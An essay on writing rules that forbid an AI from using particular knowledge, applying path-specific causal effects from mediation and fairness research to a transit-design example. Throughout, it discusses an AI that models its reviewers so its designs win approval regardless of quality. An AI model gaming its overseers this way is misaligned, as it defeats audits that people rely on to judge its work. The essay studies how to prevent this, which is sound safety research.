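# Specifying What an AI May Not Know Using Path-Specific Causal Effects

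## What would it mean to forbid an AI from knowing something?

Some proposals for making AI systems safer depend on a system not knowing certain things, such as how its reviewers judge its work or how to tell a test from real use. The obvious rule names the fact and bans it. Research on fairness in automated decisions offers another kind of rule, which forbids a fact from influencing the outcome along certain causal paths and allows it to do so along others. The main tool for this is the path-specific causal effect, the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen paths. Whether this tool can also express what an AI may not know depends on the purpose of the ban and on what "not knowing" means for a machine.

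In 2015, before today's language models, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described deliberate ignorance under the name *epistemic exclusion*, which means keeping an AI from modelling some part of reality or restricting it to a limited class of models of that part. One example was an AI that understands machines and materials but not minds. According to the entry on this design at Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the hope is that an AI with poor models of people would have trouble manipulating its programmers and would be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation was itself a thinking being. The entry also describes the restriction as very severe, since it rules out obvious ways to teach an AI what people value. In a comment beneath the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the concept seemed so unlikely to become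 relevant that it did not yet deserve attention.

### Why reviewers might want an ignorant designer

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give a fuller argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to check whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal after a limited look. They use "human model" to mean a model of those procedures, and they worry that a system that has one will satisfy the procedures instead of giving people what they want.

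Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of designing a transit system for a new city. Developers have an advanced AI that they believe, without being sure, to be safe. They run it in a sandbox on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the developers should now trust the AI with the real city depends on whether it models its reviewers. If it does not, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, it can win approval either by designing better transit or by better predicting what reviewers will let pass. The developers cannot use the audit to tell which happened, because the audit consists of the same reviewers' judgement.

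Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Now suppose the AI knows the reviewers well enough to make its bad designs look good, so that they approve 90% of those too. The probability drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%, the same as before the review. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much observing one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information the AI's outputs share with the auditing process, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose high scores are informative at first but become less so over time.

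Ignorance does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are selecting, over many rounds, for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this but argue that the pressure is much weaker than when the system itself searches for ways to win approval. They also expect ignorance to limit the damage from bugs. If a programming error flips the sign of an AI's objective, it would do less harm if the objective were about abstract puzzles than if it were about human welfare.

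They acknowledge the drawbacks. A system that does not model people is hard to put to use, because human preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful. Tasks also reveal information about the people who set them, and some things an AI might work on, such as a transit system, exist to serve people. Developers who write out an objective so that the AI need not guess their meaning usually leave out something they care about. And imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform well at some jobs.

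Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the restriction would sacrifice too much usefulness. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours a system might adopt, so the most useful systems are those that gather and correctly interpret the most bits, and a system with that many bits already understands people well enough to model them. When he and Garrabrant later discussed it, both changed their views slightly. Shah accepted that feedback on how a system reaches its answers provides far more information about people than feedback on the answers alone. He guessed ten times as much for a physics task, a figure he admitted to making up, and perhaps 1% more for sales or marketing, since those tasks already involve so much information about people. Garrabrant now based his argument on oversight. He thought that with twenty years of work,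 researchers might learn to tell a machine that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of telling legitimate reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about people. Shah still rated the approaches built on human oversight as more than a hundred times more likely to succeed.

Shah seems to have the stronger argument about general-purpose systems. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves observed that an AI trained on human text is much more likely to acquire human models than one trained in an artificial environment, and the leading systems of 2026 are trained on human text. But the argument about audits only requires that the AI not exploit what these particular reviewers tend to approve, which is much less to ask than ignorance of people in general. Shah and Garrabrant argued mostly about how much information about people a system should have,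 but how that information reaches the output may matter more.

### Receiving, representing and using

"The AI must not know X" can mean that the system never receives X, that nothing inside the system represents X, or that X makes no difference to what the system does. In practice, a system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A system can represent a fact that nobody gave it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) on data points that each gave some information about a hidden concept, but not enough to determine it. The models could still learn the concept and apply it to new tasks.

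A system can also receive and understand a fact without using it, though many fail to. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as game characters. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that somebody has hidden a mirror in the warehouse. The model plays a character standing nearby who knows no Spanish, and a companion wants to know what the mechanics were talking about. The model receives the Spanish sentence and can translate it, even though its character can't. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, which in this case would be a different object in a different place. Zhang scores a reply +1 if it mentions the fact from its own scene and −1 if it mentions the twin's, then averages the scores so that lucky guesses cancel out.

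Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above the guessing baseline, and speech they could not hear at 72 points above it. When asked separately, most of these models correctly stated what the character could perceive, so misreading explains only part of the leak. Five of six proprietary models mostly withheld the fact. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point while still passing on about 99% of what their characters were allowed to know. But changing the prompt's format, without changing what the character was allowed to know, raised the leak from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Giving the model only what the character could observe reliably stopped the leak by preventing the model from receiving the fact.

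A ban on an AI receiving a fact is the easiest kind to enforce when the fact sits in one place and can be removed. The worry about audits, though, is about the AI using the fact.

### Removing the whole variable

Most existing tools aim at whole-variable exclusion, a rule that the system may not be given, store or use a fact by any route. Developers can filter the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens (words and word fragments) from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the largest filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents weakened the model less, and matching it took about 1/30 of the computation. Developers can also try to make a trained model forget a fact, which is called unlearning.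 In one example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto raised the model's uncertainty about it, measured as entropy, from 0.252 to 1.127. Or developers can erase a concept from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from its input. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies until a classifier could guess it only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while another classifier could still name the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, an earlier method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61%.

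These achievements may be enough for some purposes, but whole-variable exclusion has two opposite faults as a general way of forbidding knowledge.

It is too weak, because other variables carry the fact back in. Yudkowsky saw this in 2015. How would one build an AI that predicts everything in the world superbly except the contents of one basement? The basement is connected to the rest of the house, and an AI under pressure to predict the house would tend to build something that was not officially a model of the basement but did the same work. An AI barred from knowing whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding up its digits, and avoid multiplying 3 by 111. (He added that practical exclusions might need only to be good enough, which is a fair standard to hold them to.)

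Unlearning has this problem because a forgotten fact can be inferred from facts the model retains. The model that had "forgotten" who created Brookfield Place still held, in weakened form, that the architects are known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. A second language model could infer the missing fact from those two. In a more familiar example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but infer it from the fact that they have the same parents. In the tests in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that needed several steps of inference often recovered unlearned knowledge more easily than direct questions did.

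A person reading the data can't see some proxies, which are variables that carry information about an excluded fact. In subliminal learning, for example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that an image generator that used the student to process its text prompts drew the student's preferred animal more often. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, with nothing a keyword search could catch. How general the effect is remains in dispute, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. Still, a preference is the kind of thing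 Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out, and a filter based on the content would miss it here.

Whole-variable exclusion is also too broad, because useful information depends on the banned fact. Wang and colleagues note that deleting every supporting fact to solve the Weasley problem badly damages the model. They instead look for the least damaging set of facts whose removal breaks every chain of inference leading to the target. These are chains of reasoning rather than causal paths, but the approach is similarly selective. Even Rathi and Radford's precise token filter slightly lowered the models' scores in biology, which is closely related to the filtered subject.

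For concept erasure the conflict is partly a matter of mathematics. Simai and colleagues can guarantee perfect erasure with nothing else lost only if the remaining content is statistically independent of the concept. Where the two are entangled, some of the content itself reveals the concept, and no method can both keep all of the content and hide the concept. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out a geometric version. Suppose a network represents two features along directions u and v of length 1, whose overlap is ρ (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones). A linear map P that leaves u untouched and sends v to zero must stretch some input by a factor of at least

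1 / √(1 − ρ²).

The factor is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6, which is harmless. It rises to about 2.3 at 0.9 and about 7 at 0.99, so the edit magnifies any noise that lies in the wrong direction. No such map exists when the overlap is 1.

### A causal diagram for the transit case

To specify one route and exclude another, we need a language that can describe routes, and causal modelling provides one. A causal diagram is a graph without cycles whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a background factor, along with a probability distribution over the background factors.

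The transit project needs four variables. Let R be the reviewers' taste, with R = 0 if they favour plain, frequent service and R = 1 if they favour showpiece stations. The reviewers write the brief, B, so their taste shapes it. Their taste has also shaped L, a log of their past verdicts, which has leaked into the material that the AI can read. The AI reads B and L and produces the design, D. As a structural causal model:

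- R = U_R
- B = f_B(R, U_B)
- L = f_L(R, U_L)
- D = f_D(B, L, U_D)

The U terms are the background factors. U_B might include the city's budget, U_L the mix of proposals that came up in past years, and U_D the randomness in the AI's output.

B and L are mediators, variables that lie on a causal route between a cause and an outcome. Taste affects the design through both. The permitted pathway is R → B → D, because reviewers state what they want in the brief and a designer who ignored it would be useless. The forbidden pathway is R → L → D, because the log shows what the reviewers let through, including errors, and an AI could learn from it that nobody on the panel ever checks the transfer times.

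An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Setting the log to a particular value ℓ is written do(L = ℓ). Observing a log leaves its causes in place, so an analyst who finds one full of approvals for grand stations learns something about the reviewers' taste and should expect the brief to be for a grand station too. If the analyst instead writes a fake log and gives it to the AI, the log is no evidence about the reviewers and the brief stays the same, so any change in the design must come through the arrow from L to D. Zhang's twin scenes are interventions in this sense, since only the hidden fact is changed between them and the test is whether the reply changes.

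The diagram shows why whole-variable exclusion fails here. No arrow runs from R straight to D, because nobody tells the AI about taste directly, so a rule against supplying R is already satisfied and changes nothing. A rule that the design must not depend on R by any route is strict enough, but the AI could obey it only by ignoring everything in the brief that reflects what its writers want.

If the log is a separate file and serves no other purpose, the developers should delete it, and they need no causal theory to decide that. The case is harder when the log also records engineering faults that the next design must avoid, when its contents are scattered through the training data, or when the AI can reconstruct much of it from other documents. The developers then want the AI to have L, or cannot keep it out, but they still don't want the reviewers' taste to affect the design through L.

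It may be possible to forbid an AI from using knowledge only when it arrives by a particular route. To test whether the AI obeyed such a ban in the transit case, we would keep the brief the same, replace the log with one that reviewers with different taste would have left, and ask whether the AI would have produced the same design.

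## What is an effect along one causal pathway?

In the test for the transit AI, the brief comes from the actual reviewers and the log comes from reviewers with different taste. No single value of R produces that combination, because setting R to a new value changes both the brief and the log. To define the effect along one route, we have to say what it means for R to have one value on that route and a different value everywhere else.

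Epidemiologists and social scientists needed a definition of such an effect long before AI developers did, because they often want to know how much of a treatment's effect goes through an intermediate step. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave one that works for both linear and nonlinear models. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) starts from the usual way of isolating a causal route, which is to hold other variables fixed.

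### Why holding variables fixed is not enough

Pearl uses an example that Hesslow published in 1976. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. The pill's total effect is how much it changes the risk of thrombosis when an experimenter decides who takes it, as in a randomised trial. The direct route would raise the risk and the route through pregnancy would lower it, so the total effect could be near zero even if the effect along each route is large.

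In principle, an experimenter can isolate the pill's direct effect on thrombosis by holding pregnancy fixed, because any remaining difference must come through the direct arrow from pill to thrombosis. The effect through pregnancy can't be isolated the same way. The experimenter would have to block the direct arrow, which has no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding the pill fixed would block that arrow, but it would also block the pill's effect on pregnancy. Pearl recounts that before 2001, researchers considered the idea of an indirect effect to have no operational meaning.

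The transit diagram is easier because each route has a variable on it, so developers could hold the brief fixed and vary the log. They would still have to choose which brief to hold. If a reviewer also chatted with the AI, the diagram would have a direct arrow from R to D, with no variable on it to hold fixed.

Pearl's solution was to change what each route transmits. A blocked route carries the value it would have had if the cause had stayed at its baseline, the reference value from which the analyst measures changes. To write this down, let X be the cause, Z the mediator and Y the outcome, with X = 0 as the baseline. Y(1) is the value Y would take under do(X = 1), and Y(1, z) is its value if someone also set Z to z. Z(0) is the value Z would take under do(X = 0). For one person, the effects of moving X from 0 to 1 are:

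- total effect: Y(1) − Y(0)
- controlled direct effect at z: Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)
- natural direct effect: Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0)
- natural indirect effect: Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0)

For a population, researchers average these differences over its members. Y(1, Z(0)) is a nested counterfactual, the value an outcome would take if some of its causes had the values they take under one setting and others had the values they take under another. Here Y responds to X = 1, but Z has the value it would take if X were 0.

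Another of Pearl's examples illustrates these definitions. A drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is how much the drug helps when the researcher picks one aspirin dose for everybody. The natural direct effect is how much it helps when each patient takes the aspirin she would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the researcher withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin she would have taken with it. There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed.

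These quantities can differ. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when she is on a drug, and the drug might work only with aspirin. The drug's controlled direct effect is zero if her aspirin intake is held at none, and a full recovery if it is held at a sufficient dose. Its natural direct effect is zero because she would take no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures her.

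The natural direct effect is harder to picture, but Pearl argues that it is useful because some policies change how variables influence each other without fixing any of them. Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to stop the drug from causing headaches. Setting every patient's headache to zero would misrepresent this change, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The natural direct effect represents it correctly, because it removes the drug's influence on aspirin use and leaves every other reason for taking aspirin in place.

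The same distinction matters when the log also records engineering faults. Fixing L at some value ℓ replaces the whole log, including the faults. L(0) is the log the project would have had if its reviewers had favoured plain service, and it differs from the actual log only in what depends on the reviewers' taste. It equals f_L(0, U_L), with the background factor U_L unchanged, so it covers the same past proposals and can record the same faults.

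### Choosing any set of routes

Direct and indirect effects divide the routes into those that pass through the mediator and those that do not, but many questions need a finer division. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses a simplified model of AZT, a harsh drug against AIDS. In the model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

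The natural direct effect of AZT on survival is the effect it would have if it produced no side effects, and the natural indirect effect is the effect the side effects alone would have. Suppose doctors suspect that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. They might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT, and compare the answer with the total effect. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect is the one they are asking about, because in their question AZT still causes pneumonia and headaches as usual.

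Avin and colleagues represent the question by blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Blocking it does not mean that nobody gets antibiotics. A patient who would have caught pneumonia anyway, and taken antibiotics for it, still gets their benefit in the calculation. A patient who catches pneumonia only because of AZT suffers the pneumonia without the antibiotics. (Whether any data could reveal this quantity is a separate question.)

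The general definition, which Avin and colleagues take over from Pearl, has five steps:

1. Choose a subgraph g, the set of arrows that may pass on the change in X.
2. For each variable, split its direct causes into those whose arrow into it belongs to g and those whose arrow does not.
3. Work out what values the causes outside g would take if X stayed at its baseline, with the same background factors.
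4. Put those baseline values into the variable's function, and leave the causes inside g free to respond.
5. In this altered model, move X from its baseline to the new value. The change in Y is the path-specific effect.

In symbols, if I stands for a variable V's direct causes inside g and O for those outside, the altered function is

f_V^g(I, U_V) = f_V(I, O(0), U_V),

where O(0) is the value of O under the baseline.

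In the transit case, developers who want to forbid R → L → D leave the arrow from the log L to the design D out of g and keep the arrow from the brief B to D. When the actual reviewers have R = 1, the altered model produces the design f_D(B(1), L(0), U_D), which responds to the actual brief and to the log that reviewers with R = 0 would have left. A rule against the forbidden pathway requires the AI to produce this design.

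The method also handles routes that share a variable. Suppose the project office files every brief in the log, which adds an arrow from B to L. There are now three routes from taste to design: through the brief alone, through the log alone, and from the brief into the log and on to the design. To isolate the effect along R → B → L → D, we need

f_D(B(0), L(0, B(1)), U_D) − D(0).

L(0, B(1)) is the log that plain-service reviewers would have left if the office had filed a showpiece brief in it. The brief has two values at once, B(1) where it affects the log and B(0) where the AI reads it directly. No intervention on B could give it both values, and Pearl used a diagram of this shape to show why the definition has to switch arrows off instead of fixing variables. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls such expressions recursively nested counterfactuals.

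With the extra arrow, the developers must also decide whether the AI may learn the reviewers' wishes from the log's copy of a brief, since reviewers are allowed to state their wishes in the brief itself. The rule "The AI must not use the log to learn the reviewers' taste" seems to forbid this, but the reason for the rule might not. Each additional arrow can raise more such questions. If taste also affected the design directly, there would be four routes, the same four into which *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) divides a total effect.

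### When two routes interact

Putting numbers on the original transit diagram shows a difficulty that the definition does not remove. Let D be the number of showpiece stations in the design. Let B = 1 if the brief asks for showpieces and L = 1 if the log shows reviewers approving them. Without the background factors, suppose that

B = R, L = R, D = 2B + 3L + 4BL.

A showpiece brief alone leads the AI to include two such stations, and a showpiece log alone leads it to include three. When both are present, it adds four more.

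| | Log as under R = 0 | Log as under R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brief as under R = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brief as under R = 1 | 2 | 9 |

Moving R from 0 to 1 raises D by 9 in total. If the change travels only through the brief, D rises by 2, and if it travels only through the log, D rises by 3. These effects add up to 5, which leaves 4 of the 9 stations unexplained. If the brief already asks for showpieces, changing the log raises D from 2 to 9, so the effect through the log is 7 instead of 3.

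Pearl's definition gives an effect of 3 along the log route when R changes from 0 to 1, and −7 when R changes from 1 to 0. These results are consistent because an effect along a route is always relative to a particular change from a particular starting point. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The same holds for the two routes here, since the total effect of 9 equals both 2 − (−7) and 3 − (−6).

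The four extra stations appear only when both routes transmit the change, so they can't be attributed to either route alone. Adding the separate effects from R = 0 leaves them out. From R = 1, removing either route's contribution is enough to lose all four, so adding the separate effects counts them twice and gives −13.

The gap can be large in a population too. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives a made-up example in which a training programme raises the exam pass rate from 24% to 70%. It also raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. That much homework raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points for students outside the programme and by 40 points for students in it. If the programme only got students to do more homework, the pass rate would rise by 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points, about 8% of the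 total gain. But if the programme could not affect homework, 0.35 × 40 = 14 points of the gain would disappear, or about 30%. So Pearl distinguishes the part of the effect for which the mediator, here homework, is sufficient from the part for which it is necessary.

To make the parts add up to the total, researchers have to account for the interaction. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes two conventions. In a sequential decomposition, analysts switch routes off in a fixed order. If they switch off the log first, they attribute 7 stations to the log and 2 to the brief. If they switch off the brief first, they attribute 6 to the brief and 3 to the log. In a reference-zero decomposition, they measure each route with the others at baseline, so they attribute 2 to the brief, 3 to the log, and the remaining 4 to neither.

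Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give the interaction a separate term. They developed their method for questions such as how alcohol affects blood pressure through body mass and a liver enzyme. Their decomposition has ten terms, but seven depend on a direct arrow from cause to outcome, which the transit diagram lacks. The remaining three are 2 for the brief, 3 for the log and 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4 for their interaction. This seems the most useful convention for writing a rule, because it shows the developers exactly what they have to decide.

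Suppose the actual reviewers favour showpieces. An AI that reads their brief, but treats the log as plain-service reviewers would have left it, includes 2 showpiece stations instead of 9. This removes both the log's separate effect and its interaction with the brief. A more lenient rule might remove only the 3 stations that the log contributes by itself, leaving 6. But 4 of those 6 would not be there without the log. If the purpose is to keep the audit independent, the lenient rule fails, because the AI still uses what it learned about its reviewers whenever the brief favours the same choice.

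Testing has the same problem. Suppose another AI follows D = 2B + 4BL. If developers give it a plain-service brief and swap the logs, the design won't change, and they may conclude that the AI ignores the log. With a showpiece brief, the same swap changes the number of showpiece stations from 2 to 6. The rule "the log route must have no effect" is therefore incomplete. It must also specify the baseline and whether an interaction between a permitted and a forbidden route counts as forbidden. Under the strictest version, swapping the logs would never change the design, whatever the brief, so both the 3 and the 4 in the original example would have to be zero.

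The baseline is not neutral either, because a preference for plain service is itself a taste. A blocked log still reflects that preference, so an AI that treats past approvals as evidence of good design could come to favour plain service solely because of the baseline.

This ambiguity disappears in an additive linear model. If D = 2B + 3L, the log adds 3 stations whatever the brief contains, the reverse change removes 3, and the effects along the two routes add up to the total of 5. Older methods in the social sciences relied on this property. In a model with M = aX and Y = bM + cX, the direct effect of X on Y is c, the indirect effect is ab, and the total is ab + c. Researchers could find the indirect effect either by multiplying two coefficients or by subtracting the direct effect from the total. Pearl observes that attempts to extend these shortcuts to nonlinear systems gave distorted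 results that could not be reconciled. We have no reason to expect additivity from an AI that reads a brief and a log together, since how it interprets one document may well depend on the other.

### What the numbers describe

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that it describes anything real. No trial can observe a patient who takes a drug along with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without the drug. Naimi and colleagues (2014) argue that the dispute over natural effects depends on whether researchers want to estimate the mathematical object or the change in the world that it represents. They think controlled direct effects may serve public health better. That view is reasonable in medicine, where an agency can recommend a dose but can't make each patient behave as she would have in other circumstances. AI developers can run the same system again with the same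 brief and a different log, though they still have to know what log the other reviewers would have left.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends the idea that influence really travels along particular paths. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* revisits a debate over the birth-control case among philosophers who defined causes as events that raise the probability of their effects. Ellery Eells denied that the pill could be relevant to thrombosis in two ways within a single population. Nancy Cartwright thought it could, but she tried to explain the two ways by differences between women. She proposed holding pregnancy fixed for women whose lack of pregnancy was not caused by the pill.

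Eells replied with an example about a telephone. Usually your call makes my phone ring and I answer, but now and then a device rings the phone at random. In one run of calls, the device rings the phone every time by coincidence. On Cartwright's approach, we would hold the ringing fixed and conclude that your calling doesn't affect whether I pick up.

Weinberger thinks both philosophers were wrong to look for path-specific effects in actual differences between people. A path-specific effect is what would happen to the same person if a change in the cause reached the outcome only along the chosen path. The structural equations for that person stay the same, and only what the other paths transmit about the cause changes. This is why the natural direct effect sets pregnancy to whatever it would have been for the same woman without the pill, rather than to a value the researcher chooses.

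Weinberger also warns against treating path-specific effects as shares of the total. When paths interact, nobody can fully separate their contributions, as the example of the four extra stations shows. He prefers to think of a path-specific effect as the way a path would transmit a particular change if the other paths did not transmit it. This requires treating one value of the cause as the default, and he leaves open whether that choice is a matter of convenience or reflects something deeper about causation.

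The appropriate default can depend on who is asking. A woman who does not take the pill may wonder what it would do to her if it had no influence on whether she became pregnant. A woman who takes it may wonder what her risk would be if she stopped but her chance of pregnancy stayed as low as it is now. Weinberger calls the first effect sufficient and the second necessary. In the transit case, developers working for plain-service reviewers might ask how many showpiece stations a showpiece log would add to their design, and the answer is 3. Developers whose design already has nine showpiece stations might ask how many it would lose if the log had come from plain-service reviewers, and the answer is 7.

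## How has fairness research used pathways to decide which information may count?

Colleges, lenders and courts use machine learning to make predictions about people. Much of the research on whether these predictions are fair concerns protected attributes, such as race and sex. Leaving the attribute out of the data, a whole-variable exclusion, fails because other variables still contain information about it. Since 2017, researchers have also written rules about the causal pathways from the attribute to the decision.

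### Forbidding every route

The strictest of these rules is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had her protected attribute been different, along with everything the attribute affects. Let A be the attribute, X the other data about her, and Ŷ(a) the prediction she would get under do(A = a). The rule requires

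Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. Both sides describe the same person with the same background factors, so the rule does not compare her with somebody else who looks similar on paper.

The easiest way to satisfy the rule is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect, but often there are none. Kusner and colleagues therefore estimate the background factors and predict from those. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them. To set a fair price, the insurer also needs to know the driver's race, so that it can subtract the contribution of race to the choice of colour and use what is left as evidence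 of aggressive driving. In a linear version of this example, ordinary regression on both variables does the subtraction automatically.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. The error was 0.929 for a predictor based on an estimate of each student's hidden "knowledge", and 0.918 for one based on what remained of each student's scores after subtracting the contributions of race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, but the last two predictors are fair only if the assumed causal model is right.

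Graduate admissions at Berkeley show why someone might want a weaker rule than counterfactual fairness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women applied to the most selective departments. Sex therefore affected admission through the choice of department. Counterfactual fairness forbids this indirect effect as well as direct bias, so the university would have to compensate women for having applied to selective departments.

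In a supplement to their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues judged the route from sex to admission through department choice acceptable because applicants choose their departments, and they offered a path-dependent version of their rule that lets this choice count. A year later the same four researchers were less sure, although the data and the diagram had not changed. They pointed out that the original study of the Berkeley data attributed women's move towards crowded and poorly funded fields to socialisation and education, and that applicants had no control over the society they grew up in.

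*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the influence of race through academic preparation but rejects its influence through test scores, because those may reflect access to test coaching. The paper is better known for arguing that such rules can produce bad decisions.

### Labelling variables instead of routes

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables instead of judging every pathway separately, which they consider tedious. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept, such as department choice. A proxy is a variable that the attribute affects and that should not influence the prediction, such as an applicant's name.

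The two labels lead to rules with opposite defaults. In the skeptic viewpoint described by Kilbertus and colleagues, every route from the attribute to the prediction is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while in their benevolent viewpoint every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. In the transit case, the brief is a resolving variable and the log is a proxy, so both rules permit the route through the brief and forbid the one through the log. But if nobody thought to label a route, such as one through a meeting transcript in which a reviewer mentions what he likes, the skeptic's rule forbids it and the benevolent rule allows it. The skeptic's default seems better for a safety rule, although it will also block some harmless routes.

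Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination using interventions. If V is the proxy, then for any two values v and v′,

Pr(Ŷ | do(V = v)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(V = v′)).

Suppose V also affects another useful feature, X, and raising V by 1 raises X by β. A predictor that ignores V but uses X breaks the rule because V still acts through X. Using X − βV instead satisfies the rule. As in the insurance example, the predictor needs the forbidden variable as an input to cancel its influence. The same is true in the linear example for the skeptic's rule, where a predictor without the protected attribute as an input can't remove the unacceptable influence on X without also removing acceptable influence.

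They also prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can settle in general whether a predictor obeys the skeptic's rule. Their proof uses two causal models that generate the same data. In one, the attribute reaches the best predictor only through the resolving variable, and in the other it also reaches it by other routes. An auditor with unlimited data but no causal diagram could not tell which model was true.

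### Two ways to remove an effect

Labels are too coarse when one variable carries both acceptable and unacceptable influence. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as a path-specific effect along forbidden routes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a similar definition but removes the effect differently. A simplified version of the second paper's linear model, with made-up numbers, shows what each method discards.

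Suppose a graduate school trains a model to predict its admissions panel's ratings. Let A be sex, with 0 for men as the baseline and 1 for women. Q is years of earlier study, T is the score on a school placement test whose questions favoured boys, C is the number of advanced courses taken afterwards, and Y is the panel's rating. The ε terms are the background factors, which average zero.

- T = 10 − 2A + Q + ε_T
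- C = 2 − A + 0.5T + ε_C
- Y = 5 − 3A + Q + T + 2C + ε_Y

The school decides that the rating may reflect women's choice to take fewer advanced courses (the arrow from A to C), but not the panel's bias (the arrow from A to Y) or the test's bias (the arrow from A to T). The panel's bias lowers a woman's rating by 3 points. The test's bias lowers her test score, T, by 2 points, and each point lost lowers her rating by 1 directly and by 2 × 0.5 = 1 through courses. The forbidden effect is therefore −3 − 2 × (1 + 1) = −7, and the permitted effect is −1 × 2 = −2.

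Nabi and Shpitser would proceed as follows:

1. Write the forbidden effect as a function of the model's parameters, α.
2. Fit the model again, choosing the α that maximises the likelihood of the data subject to l ≤ effect(α) ≤ u. The limits l and u express how much discrimination the school will tolerate, and here both are zero.
3. Predict each new applicant's rating from A and Q alone, averaging over the values that T and C could take in the refitted model.

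The refitted model represents a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one. Step 3 is needed because real applicants don't come from that world. An applicant's test score already contains the bias, and Nabi and Shpitser see no unique way to say what her score would have been without it, so they average over the possibilities. They acknowledge that this ignores known information about her but consider the loss unavoidable.

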